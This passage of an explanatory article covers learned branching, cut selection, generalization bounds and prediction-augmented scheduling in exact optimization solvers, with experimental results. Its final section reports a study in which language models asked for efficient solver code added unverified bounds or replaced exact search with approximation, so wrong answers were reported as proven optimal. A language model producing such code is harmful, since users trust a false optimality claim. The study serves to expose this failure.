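This example is artificial. With 20 blocks and a floor of one millionth, the whole objective would be worth about 0.00001. The blocks also share no constraints, so a solver that detected this could solve them one at a time. Still, the theorem shows that accurate scores don't guarantee that a model will search almost as fast as the rule it imitates. Cheng and Basu show that the same gap appears without the tiny objective if the scoring rule caps every score at 9, because the cap also creates ties. Two rules with identical scores then differ only in how they break ties, and one of them needs exponentially more subproblems.

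Another of their theorems is about wrong decisions instead of score errors. On the original version of the problem, strong branching makes n decisions. A rule that disagrees with it on k of them can need at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ × n/7 subproblems. With 100 blocks and 10 disagreements, the rule can need more than 29,000 subproblems, while strong branching needs 201. A developer who tested this rule on the subproblems that strong branching visits would measure 90% agreement.

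The measurement misses most of the errors because the rule does not visit the same subproblems as the expert. It makes its bad choice at all 1,023 subproblems in the first ten levels of its own tree. This distribution shift occurs even when the company's problems stay the same, because the training examples come from the expert's searches and the rule's early mistakes lead it to subproblems the expert never reached. Counting disagreements on the rule's own searches would probably give a better warning. In a variant of the construction, the tree grows at least in proportion to that count.

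Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases and that learned rules can work well on real families of problems. They suggest that developers add small errors to a rule's scores, break ties differently, or force some of its decisions, and then report how much the tree grows. These tests need no new training data. Cheng and Basu also favour training rules directly on tree size, which does not depend on matching an expert's scores.

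### When the expert is wrong

Imitation also assumes that the expert is worth imitating. Models that choose cuts are often trained on how far each cut lowers the solver's bound. Cheng and Basu built a problem in which this signal is a poor guide to choosing cuts, even when the model predicts it perfectly.

Each block of this problem has two binary variables, x and y. One cut lowers the block's bound by 1.15 and another by only 0.15. The stronger cut leaves x at 0.5 and y at 0.75, so the solver has to split on both, and two branches remain feasible. The weaker cut leaves x at 1 and y at 0.35. Setting y to 1 is then impossible, so the solver needs only one split to finish the block.

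With 90 blocks and a limit of 90 cuts, a solver that picks the cuts that lower the bound most builds a tree of at least 6,139 subproblems. A much simpler rule picks the cuts farthest from the current fractional solution. Here that rule chooses the weaker cuts, but its tree has at most 181 subproblems. With 180 blocks and 180 cuts, the first rule's tree has more than six million subproblems and the simpler rule's has at most 361.

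Tiny changes to the cuts themselves can slow the solver just as much. In another example, the solver may choose at most one item from each of 20 groups of three. The relaxation takes half of every item. Adding the cut x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 for each group solves the problem without branching. If the right-hand side is 1.001 instead, the cuts still close 99.8% of the gap between the relaxation and the best plan, but the tree needs 2,097,151 subproblems even with the best possible branching.

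That example is fragile because the objective counts items, so a solver that rounds its bound down, as in the van problem, would turn 20.02 into 20 and finish at once. The underlying point still matters in practice, because solver developers often loosen cuts slightly to protect against rounding errors.

Strong branching has bad cases too. In *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with 2n yes-or-no variables that a tree of at most 4n + 1 subproblems can solve. Any rule that splits only on fractional variables, including strong branching, needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The small tree splits on some variables whose relaxed value is already a whole number, which solvers normally avoid. The example relies on a reformulation that can need exponentially many constraints, so it is also unlike everyday planning problems.

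On small ordinary problems, strong branching seems to be a good rule to imitate. Dey and colleagues computed the smallest possible tree for 100 instances of each of ten problem types, with up to 20 yes-or-no variables. For every type, the average tree under strong branching was less than twice the size of the smallest. On lot-sizing, which decides how much to produce and when, strong branching averaged 131 subproblems, compared with 112 for the smallest trees and 652 for random choices. Strong branching did worst relative to the smallest tree on a portfolio problem, with 171 subproblems against 97. Dey and colleagues warn that these results may not extend to larger problems, but on small ones they suggest that a bad copy of strong branching is a bigger danger than strong branching itself.

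### What training data can guarantee

Other theoretical results give conditions under which good performance on training problems carries over to new ones. *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantees of this kind for branching. The guarantees assume that a company's problems, such as an airline's daily scheduling problems, are random draws from one fixed distribution. The branching rule scores each candidate as μ times the smaller drop in the bound plus (1 − μ) times the larger drop, where μ is an adjustable weight. A developer solves a sample of problems with different weights and keeps the weight that gives the smallest trees on average.

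This could easily fail, because tree size does not change smoothly with μ. Balcan and colleagues show this by joining two impossible puzzles. One asks for a choice of items from a set of three such that twice the number chosen equals 3. The other is the same puzzle with a larger odd number in place of 3. The solver only has to prove one of them impossible, which takes a few splits for the small puzzle and exponentially many for the large one. Because μ determines which puzzle the solver works on first, raising μ just past some threshold turns a tiny tree into a huge one. They also prove that for any fixed list of values to try, there are problem distributions on which every value in the list gives exponentially large trees, while values between them give tiny ones. The open-source solver SCIP set μ to 5/6 on every problem because that value did best in a comparison of five.

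The guarantee is possible because, as μ varies, the tree changes only at a finite number of thresholds. This limits the number of distinct behaviours, so a finite sample is enough to compare them. For common scoring rules, the required number of training problems grows only quadratically with the number of variables.

Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, extended the theory to neural networks. For every setting of the rule's parameters at once, the gap between the average cost on N training problems and the true average is, with high probability, at most a constant times

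H × √((P + log(1/δ)) / N).

Here H is a cap on the work spent on one problem, such as the number of subproblems after which the developer stops the solver. P measures how many different behaviours the rule can produce, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Using four times as many training problems halves the bound.

For a neural network with two hidden layers and 10,000 weights that chooses among 100 candidates up to 1,000 times per problem, the formula puts P at roughly 90 million, ignoring constant factors. The bound drops below the cap H only when the developer has more than about 90 million training problems, and a company that plans once a day collects 365 a year. A second version of the bound uses the number of decisions actually made in the training runs and can be much tighter. But if a network performs well after a few thousand training problems, the worst-case theory can't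 explain why.

The guarantee also covers only new problems from the same distribution. If the depot moves, the true average in the formula still refers to problems with the old depot. Balcan and colleagues found in experiments that the best weight for one distribution could produce much larger trees on another. After a shift, only the cap still holds. Suppose trees average 200 subproblems, the cap is one million, and 5% of days now bring an unfamiliar kind of problem. The average could then rise to about 50,000. Lowering the cap reduces this risk but makes the solver stop without a proof more often.

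### Running two searches side by side

The planner can guard against an exponential slowdown by running the learned solver and the default solver on the same problem, giving each half of the computing time, and stopping when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster solver would take alone. In the 20-block example, that is the work of about 82 subproblems instead of more than two million. Whichever solver finishes first has a valid proof for the full problem, since a branching rule cannot make the proof invalid.

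Equal shares lose most of the benefit of learning under ordinary conditions. The routing rules of You and colleagues, described earlier, cut solving time by about 45% on one type of problem, so a solve that took 100 minutes would take about 55. With equal shares it would take up to 110 minutes, which is longer than without learning. On a single machine, equal shares save time only if the learned rule more than halves the solving time.

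Unequal time shares reduce this slowdown. If the learned solver gets 80% of the time, the same solve takes up to 69 minutes. But if the learned rule fails completely, the solve could take five times as long as with the default solver alone. Running each solver on its own computer avoids this trade-off. The two solvers can also exchange incumbents and bounds, because both work on the same problem.

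This race does not work when the learned component deletes options. The solver with the reduced problem may finish first because the best plan is no longer in it, so the planner has to let both methods finish and keep the better plan. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos, 2026) builds this into an algorithm that assigns jobs to machines of different speeds so that the last job finishes as early as possible. A classical method from 1990 quickly finds a schedule at most twice as long as the best one. Guaranteeing a schedule less than 1.5 times as long as the best is NP-hard, so researchers expect no fast method to do it.

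One scheduling algorithm takes a prediction of where the longest jobs should go. It fixes those assignments, tries adding a limited number of long jobs that the prediction missed, and uses a relaxation to place the rest. It then compares the results with the classical schedule and returns the shortest. With an accurate prediction, the schedule is close to the best possible. Long jobs that the prediction puts on the wrong machine make the schedule worse by the extra load they cause, but it is never more than twice as long as the best one. Searching for missed jobs takes more computing time, and the user decides how much to allow.

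### Jobs of unknown length

Keeping the better of two finished schedules requires knowing how long each one takes. In a repair workshop or a computer cluster, the length of a job is often known only when it ends. In the standard version of this problem, one machine has n jobs, all available at the start. It can interrupt a job and resume it later without penalty, and it can divide its time among several jobs. The goal is to minimize the sum of the completion times.

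If the lengths were known, running the shortest job first would minimize the sum of completion times. For jobs of 1, 2 and 6 hours, that sum is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. Without the lengths, the best deterministic method is Round-Robin, which divides the machine equally among all unfinished jobs. The same jobs then finish after 3, 5 and 9 hours, for a total of 17.

Round-Robin does worst when all jobs have the same length. Ten one-hour jobs all finish at hour 10, so their completion times add up to 100, while running them one after another gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. For n equal jobs the ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2.

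Now suppose a model predicts which jobs are shorter. Running jobs in the predicted order is optimal if the predictions are right, but can be far from optimal if they are wrong. If the model puts a 1,000-hour job ahead of 99 one-hour jobs, the total completion time is about 17 times the optimum, and this ratio grows with the length of the long job.

Researchers measure this danger with consistency, the worst-case ratio to the optimum when the prediction is right, and robustness, the worst-case ratio for any prediction. Trusting the prediction blindly gives a consistency of 1, but its robustness ratio has no upper limit. Round-Robin ignores the prediction, so both of its ratios are 2.

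Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed the first compromise in 2018. Their method, time sharing, gives part of the machine to the predicted order and the rest to Round-Robin, much like the race between two solvers. If its consistency is c, its robustness is (2c − 1)/(c − 1). To keep robustness at 3, time sharing has to give two thirds of the machine to Round-Robin, and its consistency is then 2, no better than ignoring the prediction.

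### The exact trade-off

In late 2026, Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, found the best possible trade-off for deterministic algorithms, meaning those that make no random choices. If an algorithm must have robustness R, with R greater than 2, its best possible consistency is

c(R) = R(1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))).

For R = 3, the fraction (R + 2)/R² is 5/9 and the exponent is 3/5, which gives 3 × (1 − (4/9)^0.6), or about 1.16. An algorithm can therefore stay within 16% of the optimum when the prediction is right and within three times the optimum when it is wrong. Time sharing with the same consistency guarantees only about 8.4 times the optimum when the prediction is wrong.

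| Robustness R | Best possible consistency | Consistency of time sharing at this robustness | Robustness of time sharing at the best possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.16 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 97 |

At every moment, the algorithm that achieves this keeps the total waiting time so far to at most R times what the optimum would be if every unfinished job ended right then. Each unfinished job adds one hour to the total for every hour it waits.

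Any deterministic algorithm with robustness R has to follow this rule. A job's length is unknown until it ends, so all the jobs could end at any moment, and an algorithm whose cost was above the limit at that moment would break its guarantee. The rule is also sufficient, because once all jobs have finished, the cost so far is the total cost and the hypothetical optimum is the real one. Within this limit, the algorithm gives as much of the machine as it can to the job that comes next in the predicted order.

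With ten jobs and R = 3, running the predicted shortest job alone breaks the rule immediately. If all ten jobs ended after an hour, their total completion time would be 10 hours, but the optimum would be 1 hour. The algorithm instead gives that job 53% of the machine and divides the rest among the other nine. The total after an hour would still be 10 hours, but the optimum would be 3.33 hours, which puts the algorithm exactly at the limit of three times the optimum.

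If all ten jobs take one hour and the prediction is right, the first job finishes after 1.9 hours. The second gets 78% of the machine, because the finished job has raised the hypothetical optimum and left more room. From the third job on, the algorithm runs one job at a time. The completion times add up to about 60.5 hours, which is 10% above the optimum of 55 and far below Round-Robin's 100.

Benomar and Perchet prove that no algorithm can do better by considering many jobs of equal length and applying the rule at every completion. By each completion, the algorithm must have spent some time on jobs further down the order, and that time delays the rest. An earlier lower bound by Wei and Zhang was too low because it used only the first completion.

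The lower bound holds even for algorithms that receive exact job lengths, while the optimal algorithm uses only the predicted order. A shift therefore does harm only if it changes which jobs are longer than others. If new equipment makes every job take 30% longer, for example, the order stays the same and the consistency guarantee still applies.

Benomar and Perchet give a randomized algorithm that uses predicted lengths and, for consistencies up to about 1.58, achieves a better trade-off than any deterministic algorithm can. Its guarantee holds on average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can turn out worse. The best possible randomized trade-off is still unknown.

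### Brittleness

Consistency measures how well an algorithm performs when predictions are perfect, which almost never happens, and robustness measures how well it performs when they are arbitrarily bad. An algorithm can do well on both measures and still perform badly when the prediction is slightly off. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can make it perform as badly as the robustness bound allows.

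A small prediction error can push an algorithm close to its worst-case bound, as in the search for an object on a long straight road. The searcher does not know which direction the object is in, but has a prediction of its position. One optimal algorithm walks back and forth over growing distances, with one turn exactly at the predicted spot. In its standard setting, the distance walked is at most 3 times the distance to the object if the prediction is right and at most 9 times in any case. If the object lies one step beyond the predicted spot, the searcher turns around just before reaching it. The searcher then walks far in the other direction and comes all the way back, so the distance walked rises from about 3 to about 9 times the distance to the object.

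Aiming a random distance past the predicted spot protects against small prediction errors. With a moderate amount of randomness, the average ratio for a perfect prediction rises from 3 to 4, but the average is at most 4.24 if the prediction is 1% short, and the worst case is still 9.

Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, independently found the same lower bound for large numbers of jobs and also gave bounds for each fixed number of jobs. Their algorithm's robustness is at most 1.5 times the best possible value. At a consistency of 1.16, it guarantees a robustness of about 3.3, compared with 3 for the optimal algorithm. But it returns to Round-Robin at the first job whose length differs from the prediction. Predicted lengths are almost never exact, so in practice this would usually happen when the first job finishes.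 Li and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates small errors but has slightly weaker guarantees.

In 2026, Benomar and Perchet compared the algorithms on 100 simulated jobs, all set to a robustness of 3. Their algorithm's schedules were 3% to 9% worse than the optimum when the predictions were accurate, and 53% worse when jobs had an average length of 1 and prediction errors were about 1.4. The algorithm of Li and colleagues was 19% worse than the optimum with perfect predictions and matched Round-Robin with any error. When the errors were extremely large and a few jobs were far longer than the rest, the optimal algorithm did worse than Round-Robin but stayed below three times the optimum. The results are encouraging, but nobody has proved that its schedules always get worse gradually as the prediction error grows.

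### Where the scheduling theorems apply

Worst-case ratios can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, point out that consistency and robustness both take the worst case over all possible predictions, so one unfavorable prediction can determine both numbers. They instead compute both ratios for each prediction.

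Li and colleagues apply this to the problem of deciding whether to rent skis by the day or buy them without knowing how long the season will last. They find that some existing algorithms with the best overall trade-off perform worse than necessary for particular predictions, and they improve those algorithms. For scheduling two jobs, they show that the known algorithm is already optimal for every prediction.

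The exact trade-off for scheduling also assumes that jobs can be paused and resumed and that all jobs are available at the start. Many companies cannot meet these assumptions, since a furnace cannot stop halfway through a batch and new jobs arrive during the day. Benomar and Perchet note that their rule about the cost so far still makes sense for jobs of different importance, jobs that arrive later and several identical machines. They expect the algorithm to extend to these cases but have not proved it. Exact trade-offs are known for only a few other problems, such as ski rental and converting money at changing exchange rates.

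General solvers have no comparable guarantee, and some learned components inside them have no robustness. The filter that always loads parcel A finds the best load whenever A belongs in it, so its consistency is 1, but there is no limit on the loss when the filter is wrong. If parcels B and C were worth 1,000 each on the morning with the smaller van, the filter would still load A, and the company would carry goods worth 20 instead of 2,000.

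## Experiments with learned search rules and machine-written code in exact solvers

Mathematicians constructed the problems that produce the exponential slowdowns in the theorems. Experiments test learned components on more ordinary problems. Most experiments on learned branching follow a design that Gasse and colleagues introduced in 2019. They trained the graph network described earlier to imitate strong branching on one family of problems, installed it in SCIP in place of the default branching rule, and timed the solver on new problems from the same family, including larger ones.

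### The standard experiment

Gasse and colleagues used four families of randomly generated problems, and later papers have mostly kept them. Two are the set covering and facility location problems mentioned earlier. The third is the combinatorial auction, in which people bid on bundles of items and the auctioneer picks the most valuable combination of bids that have no items in common. The fourth is maximum independent set, where the goal is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked.

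Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, follow this design closely. They generated 10,000 training problems per family. While SCIP solved problems from this set, it ran strong branching at a random 5% of the subproblems, which produced 100,000 examples of the expert's choices. They then compared the learned rules with SCIP's default on 20 small, 20 medium and 20 large problems, running SCIP on each problem with five random seeds and a one-hour limit per run.

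Researchers usually report the solving time and the number of subproblems. The number of subproblems does not depend on the computer, but it leaves out the time spent running the model. It also favors SCIP's default rule, because that rule sometimes runs strong branching, whose by-products shrink the tree without adding to the count.

Experiments usually average solving times with a geometric mean, which a few very slow problems barely change. Suppose a rule solves 99 problems in 10 seconds each and reaches the one-hour limit on the last one. The ordinary average is 46 seconds, but the commonly used version of the geometric mean is 10.7 seconds. Because the last run stops at the limit, we also can't tell whether it would have finished after 61 minutes or a year. These experiments can show that a learned rule is usually faster, but they provide little information about rare, extreme slowdowns.

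The distribution shift in most of these tests is also mild. The same generator produces the training problems and the larger test problems, so the tests include no change like a new depot or new time windows. Researchers also simplify the solver. Bayramoğlu and colleagues allow cuts only at the root and switch off restarts, which isolates the effect of branching but removes interactions that would occur in a company's solver.

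### Larger problems from the same family

Even a change in size can remove the advantage of a learned rule. Bayramoğlu and colleagues compared the graph network with a much smaller model of their own, which scores each candidate with a weighted sum of its features and products of pairs of features. For set covering, they trained both on small problems and got these results:

| Branching rule | Small, average seconds | Medium, average seconds | Large, average seconds | Large, solved out of 100 |
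|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 6.7 | 60 | 1,281 | 65 |
| Graph network on an ordinary processor | 7.3 | 125 | 3,250 | 19 |
| Graph network on a graphics processor | 4.4 | 48 | 1,515 | 63 |
| Small model on an ordinary processor | 3.7 | 40 | 1,196 | 69 |

With a graphics processor, the graph network beat the default on small and medium problems and lost to it on large ones. Without one, it lost at all three sizes because the solver must wait for the network at every split. The small model beat the default at all three sizes, taking 45% less time on small problems but only 7% less on large ones. It has about 1,600 parameters, compared with the network's 64,000, and it matched strong branching on 57.8% of test decisions, compared with the network's 62.4%.

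Retraining on larger problems recovers some of the loss. On large independent set problems, the small model trained on small problems solved 34 of 100 within an hour, fewer than the default's 41. A version trained on large problems solved 40 and cut the average time from 974 to 500 seconds. Its training data came from an average of five solved problems, so a company whose problems have grown could feasibly retrain a model of this kind.

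In *LLM4Branch*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the branching rule as a short Python function. The function scores each candidate variable from at most ten measurements, such as how far its value is from a whole number and how much the bound moved in earlier splits on that variable. In each of 200 rounds, the language model received earlier rules with their results and wrote a new one. A separate program then tuned the new rule's numerical weights by running SCIP on four training problems. The process took six to ten hours and cost about 20 cents in model fees.

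On the largest independent set problems, SCIP solved 39 of 80 with the machine-written rule and 27 with its default rule. On the largest set covering problems, it solved 61 with the machine-written rule and 60 with the default. On the largest auction problems, it solved all 80 with the default and averaged 222 seconds, while with the machine-written rule it solved 79 and averaged 245 seconds.

The same tests include a small neural network that uses the same measurements. On small auctions it took 1.2 seconds on average, against 2.1 for the default, and on medium auctions it took 15.9 seconds against 21.6. On the largest auctions it took 470 seconds, more than twice as long as the default, a reversal that tests on small and medium auctions alone would have missed.

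Hou and colleagues selected branching rules by the size of the search tree. Their rule for independent set problems picks the same variable as strong branching only 24.7% of the time, less often than any other learned rule in the comparison, yet it was the fastest. When they repeated the process and selected for agreement with strong branching instead, agreement rose to 39.4% and the average solving time rose from 10.9 to 45.2 seconds. Cheng and Basu had proved that agreement with an expert rule can be a poor guide to tree size, and the same thing happened here on problems that were not designed to cause it.

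Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, train one model to choose both which variable to split on and which open subproblem to process next. The model's input includes a running record of the search. They tested it on problems about twice as large as the training problems. The table gives average seconds, then the average number of subproblems.

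| Rules | Set covering | Auctions | Facility location | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 25.7 / 667 | 2,174 / 21,106 | 748 / 1,390 | 1,218 / 13,517 |
| Graph network for splits only | 29.0 / 463 | 619 / 11,772 | 747 / 1,476 | 460 / 6,086 |
| Liu and colleagues | 37.3 / 403 | 791 / 5,134 | 622 / 1,249 | 412 / 1,180 |

The new model needed the fewest subproblems in every family. But on set covering it took 45% longer than the hand-written rules, because running the model took more time than the smaller tree saved. For the same reason, the simpler graph network was faster than the new model on auctions. The hand-written rules in this comparison are fairly weak, because they split by pseudocosts alone, while SCIP's default combines pseudocosts with strong branching.

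Two older learned rules in the same tests did much worse on the larger problems. One chooses which subproblem to process next. On facility location problems of the training size, it took 28.7 seconds, compared with 41.3 for the hand-written rules, but on the larger ones it took 2,114 seconds, compared with 748. The other, a branching rule trained by trial and error, took 1.7 times as long as the hand-written rules on ordinary set covering and 20 times as long on the larger problems.

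Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of the shift that arises when a learned rule visits subproblems its expert never reached. They trained their model in rounds. After each round they let the current model control the search, recorded the situations it reached, asked the slow expert what it would have done, and added the answers to the training data. A version trained on the same amount of data, all from the expert's own searches, performed worse in every problem family. It needed 374 subproblems instead of 164 on facility location, and 5.4 seconds instead of 2.8 on set covering. This kind of shift therefore hurts performance in practice, and developers can reduce it by training in rounds, though they must run the expert again after each one.

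### From one family to another

Changing the problem family is a harder test than changing the problem size. Lodi reports that the graph network trained on set covering copes well with larger set covering problems but poorly with facility location. The network's design probably explains part of this. It applies the same weights to every variable and constraint, so it can process a problem of any size, and a bigger set covering problem mostly contains more of the same patterns, while facility location has different ones. In the standard test sets of Liu and colleagues, a set covering problem has 1,000 yes-or-no variables and nothing else, while a facility location problem has 100 yes-or-no variables and 10,000 continuous ones. A measurement such as the number of constraints a variable appears in can mean something different in the two families.

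Hou and colleagues tested every rule on every family. The table shows average solving times in seconds on small problems.

| Problems | Set covering rule | Auction rule | Facility location rule | Independent set rule | SCIP's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 3.21 | 5.29 | 5.43 | 6.08 | 5.67 |
| Auctions | 1.30 | 1.09 | 3.64 | 2.01 | 2.05 |
| Facility location | 58.57 | 75.47 | 30.07 | 75.17 | 42.07 |
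| Independent set | 21.92 | 20.88 | 69.87 | 10.91 | 24.48 |

Each rule is the best one on its own family. On unfamiliar families, the rules beat SCIP's default in six of twelve pairings, several of them narrowly. Hou and colleagues conclude that their rules tend to generalize well, which is true of the set covering rule on auctions. But all three rules from other families were 39% to 79% slower than the default on facility location, and the facility location rule took almost three times as long as the default on independent set. These are also the easiest problems in the study, and some learned rules lost their lead on larger problems even within a family, so the results are probably too favourable to show much about how the rules would perform if family and size changed together.

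In *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025) trained a branching rule by trial and error on 25 problems from two public libraries, MIPLIB and CORAL, and tested it on 66 others. They used no generated families. The libraries mix scheduling, covering, location and other problems, so nearly every test problem differed in some way from the training problems.

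The new rule needed fewer subproblems than earlier learned rules on 73% to 79% of the test problems, depending on the earlier rule. It beat plain pseudocosts on 67% of the problems, but SCIP's default on only 18%. Papers that compare only with plain pseudocosts can therefore make learned rules look better than they would be in use.

Comparing the rules by number of subproblems is somewhat unfair to the learned rule, because the count does not fully include the default's strong branching. Ben Mhamed and colleagues also measured how quickly the gap closes during the run, and on that measure the learned rule beat the default on 47% of the problems. However, they ran SCIP in an artificial setting, with its heuristics for finding plans switched off and the optimal value given at the start, so it only had to prove that no plan was better. This makes sense for comparing branching rules, but it does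 not show how much time a company would gain or lose.

On mixed collections of problems, the evidence favours SCIP's default rules over learned ones. Learned rules clearly perform better only when the new problems closely resemble the training problems. The solver's proof remains valid even when a learned rule performs poorly on new problems.

### Predicting part of the solution

Learned solution prediction carries a different risk because it usually removes plans from the search. Like some of the reductions described earlier, the predict-and-search method (Han et al., 2023) sets the variables that a neural network is most confident about to their predicted values. It then lets the solver change up to a fixed number of these values.

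In the van problem, suppose a network trained on vans with a capacity of 11 predicts A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, but today's van holds only 10. If the solver may not overturn any guess, the restricted problem has no solution, since A and B together weigh 11. If it may overturn one, the best load it can reach is A alone, worth 20, and it will report a gap of zero. Reaching B and C, worth 31, requires overturning two guesses, those for A and C. A higher limit on overturned guesses protects better against wrong predictions but leaves a larger problem to solve.

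Pu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *RoME*, tried to make the predictions work on unfamiliar problem families. They trained one network on independent set, set covering and an item-placement problem, and also tested it on auctions and a workload-assignment problem, both absent from the training data. The network contains several sub-networks and a component that weights them for each problem. Training put extra weight on whichever family currently had the worst predictions. Each run lasted up to 1,000 seconds. The percentages below are distances from a reference, usually the best plan that Gurobi found in an hour, and are not proven gaps.

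On auctions, Gurobi alone ended 0.22% below the reference on average. With predictions from the new network, it ended 0.04% below, although the network had never trained on auctions. Plain predict-and-search, with a network trained on auctions, ended 0.25% below, slightly worse than Gurobi alone. It found a better solution than Gurobi alone on 43 of 100 auctions and a worse one on 57, so predictions can worsen the solution even on the type of problem the network was trained on.

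The good result on auctions depended heavily on a training setting. During training, Pu and colleagues add random noise to the network's internal summary of each problem and penalize the network when its output changes. They tried four noise strengths:

| Noise strength | Set covering, a training family: distance from the reference | Auctions, an unseen family: distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
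| 0.05 | 0.05% | 6.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.15 | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 0.20 | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Gurobi alone | 0.46% | 0.22% |

On set covering, the four networks performed almost identically, and all did much better than Gurobi alone. On auctions, two of them lost 4% to 6% of the plan's value, about 20 to 30 times as much as Gurobi alone. A developer who tested only on set covering would have had no reason to prefer one network over another. Other design changes had the same effect. With a single output layer instead of several, the loss stayed at 0.15% on set covering but rose to 5.4% on auctions.

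It is therefore hard to say how well the network would do on a family that its developers had not looked at. Pu and colleagues also used different search settings for each family, including the two unseen ones. On auctions, the method fixed 350 variables and let the solver overturn 55 of them, while plain predict-and-search fixed 600 and allowed one change. These settings were probably tuned for auctions, even though the network had not been trained on auction problems.

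Pu and colleagues then ran the network on 20 problems from MIPLIB with a time limit of one hour. Using the network gave a better plan than Gurobi alone on nine problems, an equally good one on eight and a worse one on three. The worst of those three was 3.2% worse than Gurobi's plan. Plain predict-and-search was better than Gurobi on three of the 20 and worse on ten. On a minimization problem with a best known objective value of about 62,832, Gurobi reached 64,453 and plain predict-and-search reached 71,234. These problems are more realistic than the generated families, but there are only 20, and Pu and colleagues chose them partly for their similarity to one another.

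Infeasibility is harder to judge, because Pu and colleagues report the quality of the plans but not how often the restricted problem had no solution. The network predicts each variable separately, so nothing ensures that its guesses satisfy the constraints together, and more of them are likely to conflict on an unfamiliar problem. A company would at least notice if the restricted problem had no solution, but it would not notice the losses of 4% to 6% on the auctions.

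### Programs that replace the solver

Language models can also write entire optimization programs. In *Distribution-Aware Programming*, Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 64 example problems from one source and asked it to find a recurring pattern and write a program that uses it. For example, given map-colouring problems built around a ring, the model wrote a program that can often colour them in a single pass instead of searching.

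Across 21 sources, the machine-written programs ran 345 times faster than Gurobi on average and reached 97.1% of optimal quality. They also did well on problems from PACE, an annual competition for optimization programs. In one contest for exact solvers, the machine-written program took less than a hundredth of a second per problem, and its results were 3.4% worse than those of an entrant that took almost five minutes.

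Much of this speed comes from giving up the proof. The program returns a plan without a bound, so its user cannot tell whether the plan is 1% or 30% worse than optimal. Koganti and colleagues tested the programs on new problems from the same sources, and note that such specialized programs may do worse under distribution shift. A program that relies on a ring has no general search to fall back on when the ring disappears, unless someone wrote one. Even without shift, average quality on the map-colouring sources was only 86.8%.

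### The heuristic trap

It seems safer to keep the exact solver and have a language model write only the problem description. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* on 4,577 instances of 100 types of scheduling, packing, routing and puzzle problems. For each type, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one program in plain Python, one in Python with Google's OR-Tools solver, and one in MiniZinc, a modelling language, which ran on the same solver.

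Wang and colleagues made every request twice, first asking only for a correct program, then also asking for efficiency and suggesting standard techniques such as tighter limits on variables, extra constraints and a better search order. A model could revise its program up to four times if the program crashed or was too slow, but the answers were not checked for correctness at this stage. Wang and colleagues then ran the programs on all instances for up to 256 seconds each and compared the answers with a trusted reference model.

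With OR-Tools in Python, the combination that produced the most correct answers, the results were as follows:

| Language model | Correct, plain request | Correct, efficiency request | Share of returned answers that were correct, plain request | Share of returned answers that were correct, efficiency request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9% | 36.5% | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2% | 71.1% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
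| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

DeepSeek's programs answered slightly more instances after the efficiency request, but wrong answers rose from 8.4% of all instances to 17.3%. Results for the two stronger models barely changed. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. The kind of mistake still matters, because an exact solver accepts a wrong constraint from any model.

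Asking for efficient code also produced little speed-up. Wang and colleagues report median speed-ups of 1.03 to 1.12 times, mostly from MiniZinc. For the two Python versions the median was about 1.0, and between 40% and 63% of the instances that both programs solved correctly took longer with the program meant to be efficient. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the heuristic trap, in which the language model adds something that should help the search but instead damages the answer. The study limited runs to 256 seconds, so it could not detect gains that appear only in longer runs.

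Wang and colleagues examined the programs for the causes. In plain Python, 16% of the programs written for the efficiency request replaced a complete search with an approximate one. In two MiniZinc programs, GPT-5.3-Codex no longer asked for the best solution, but for any solution that reached a target value it had not proved optimal. Those two programs lost an average of 33 percentage points of correct answers. With OR-Tools, 13.5% of the programs contained an unverified "tight" bound.

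A made-up example with the van shows how such a bound causes a wrong answer:

1. The language model wants to speed up the solver by limiting how many parcels the van can carry.
2. It divides the capacity by the weight of the heaviest parcel and rounds down. For the van, 10/6 gives 1.
3. It adds the constraint A + B + C ≤ 1 to the problem.
4. The solver finds that the best load allowed is A alone, worth 20, and proves that no other allowed load is worth more. It reports OPTIMAL.
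5. The real best load, B and C, is worth 31. It contains two parcels, so the new constraint excluded it before the search started.

The correct formula divides by the weight of the lightest parcel, which gives a limit of 2. The wrong formula gives the same limit as the correct one whenever all parcels weigh the same, so a test on identical parcels would miss the mistake. Checking that the load fits would miss it too, because parcel A fits.

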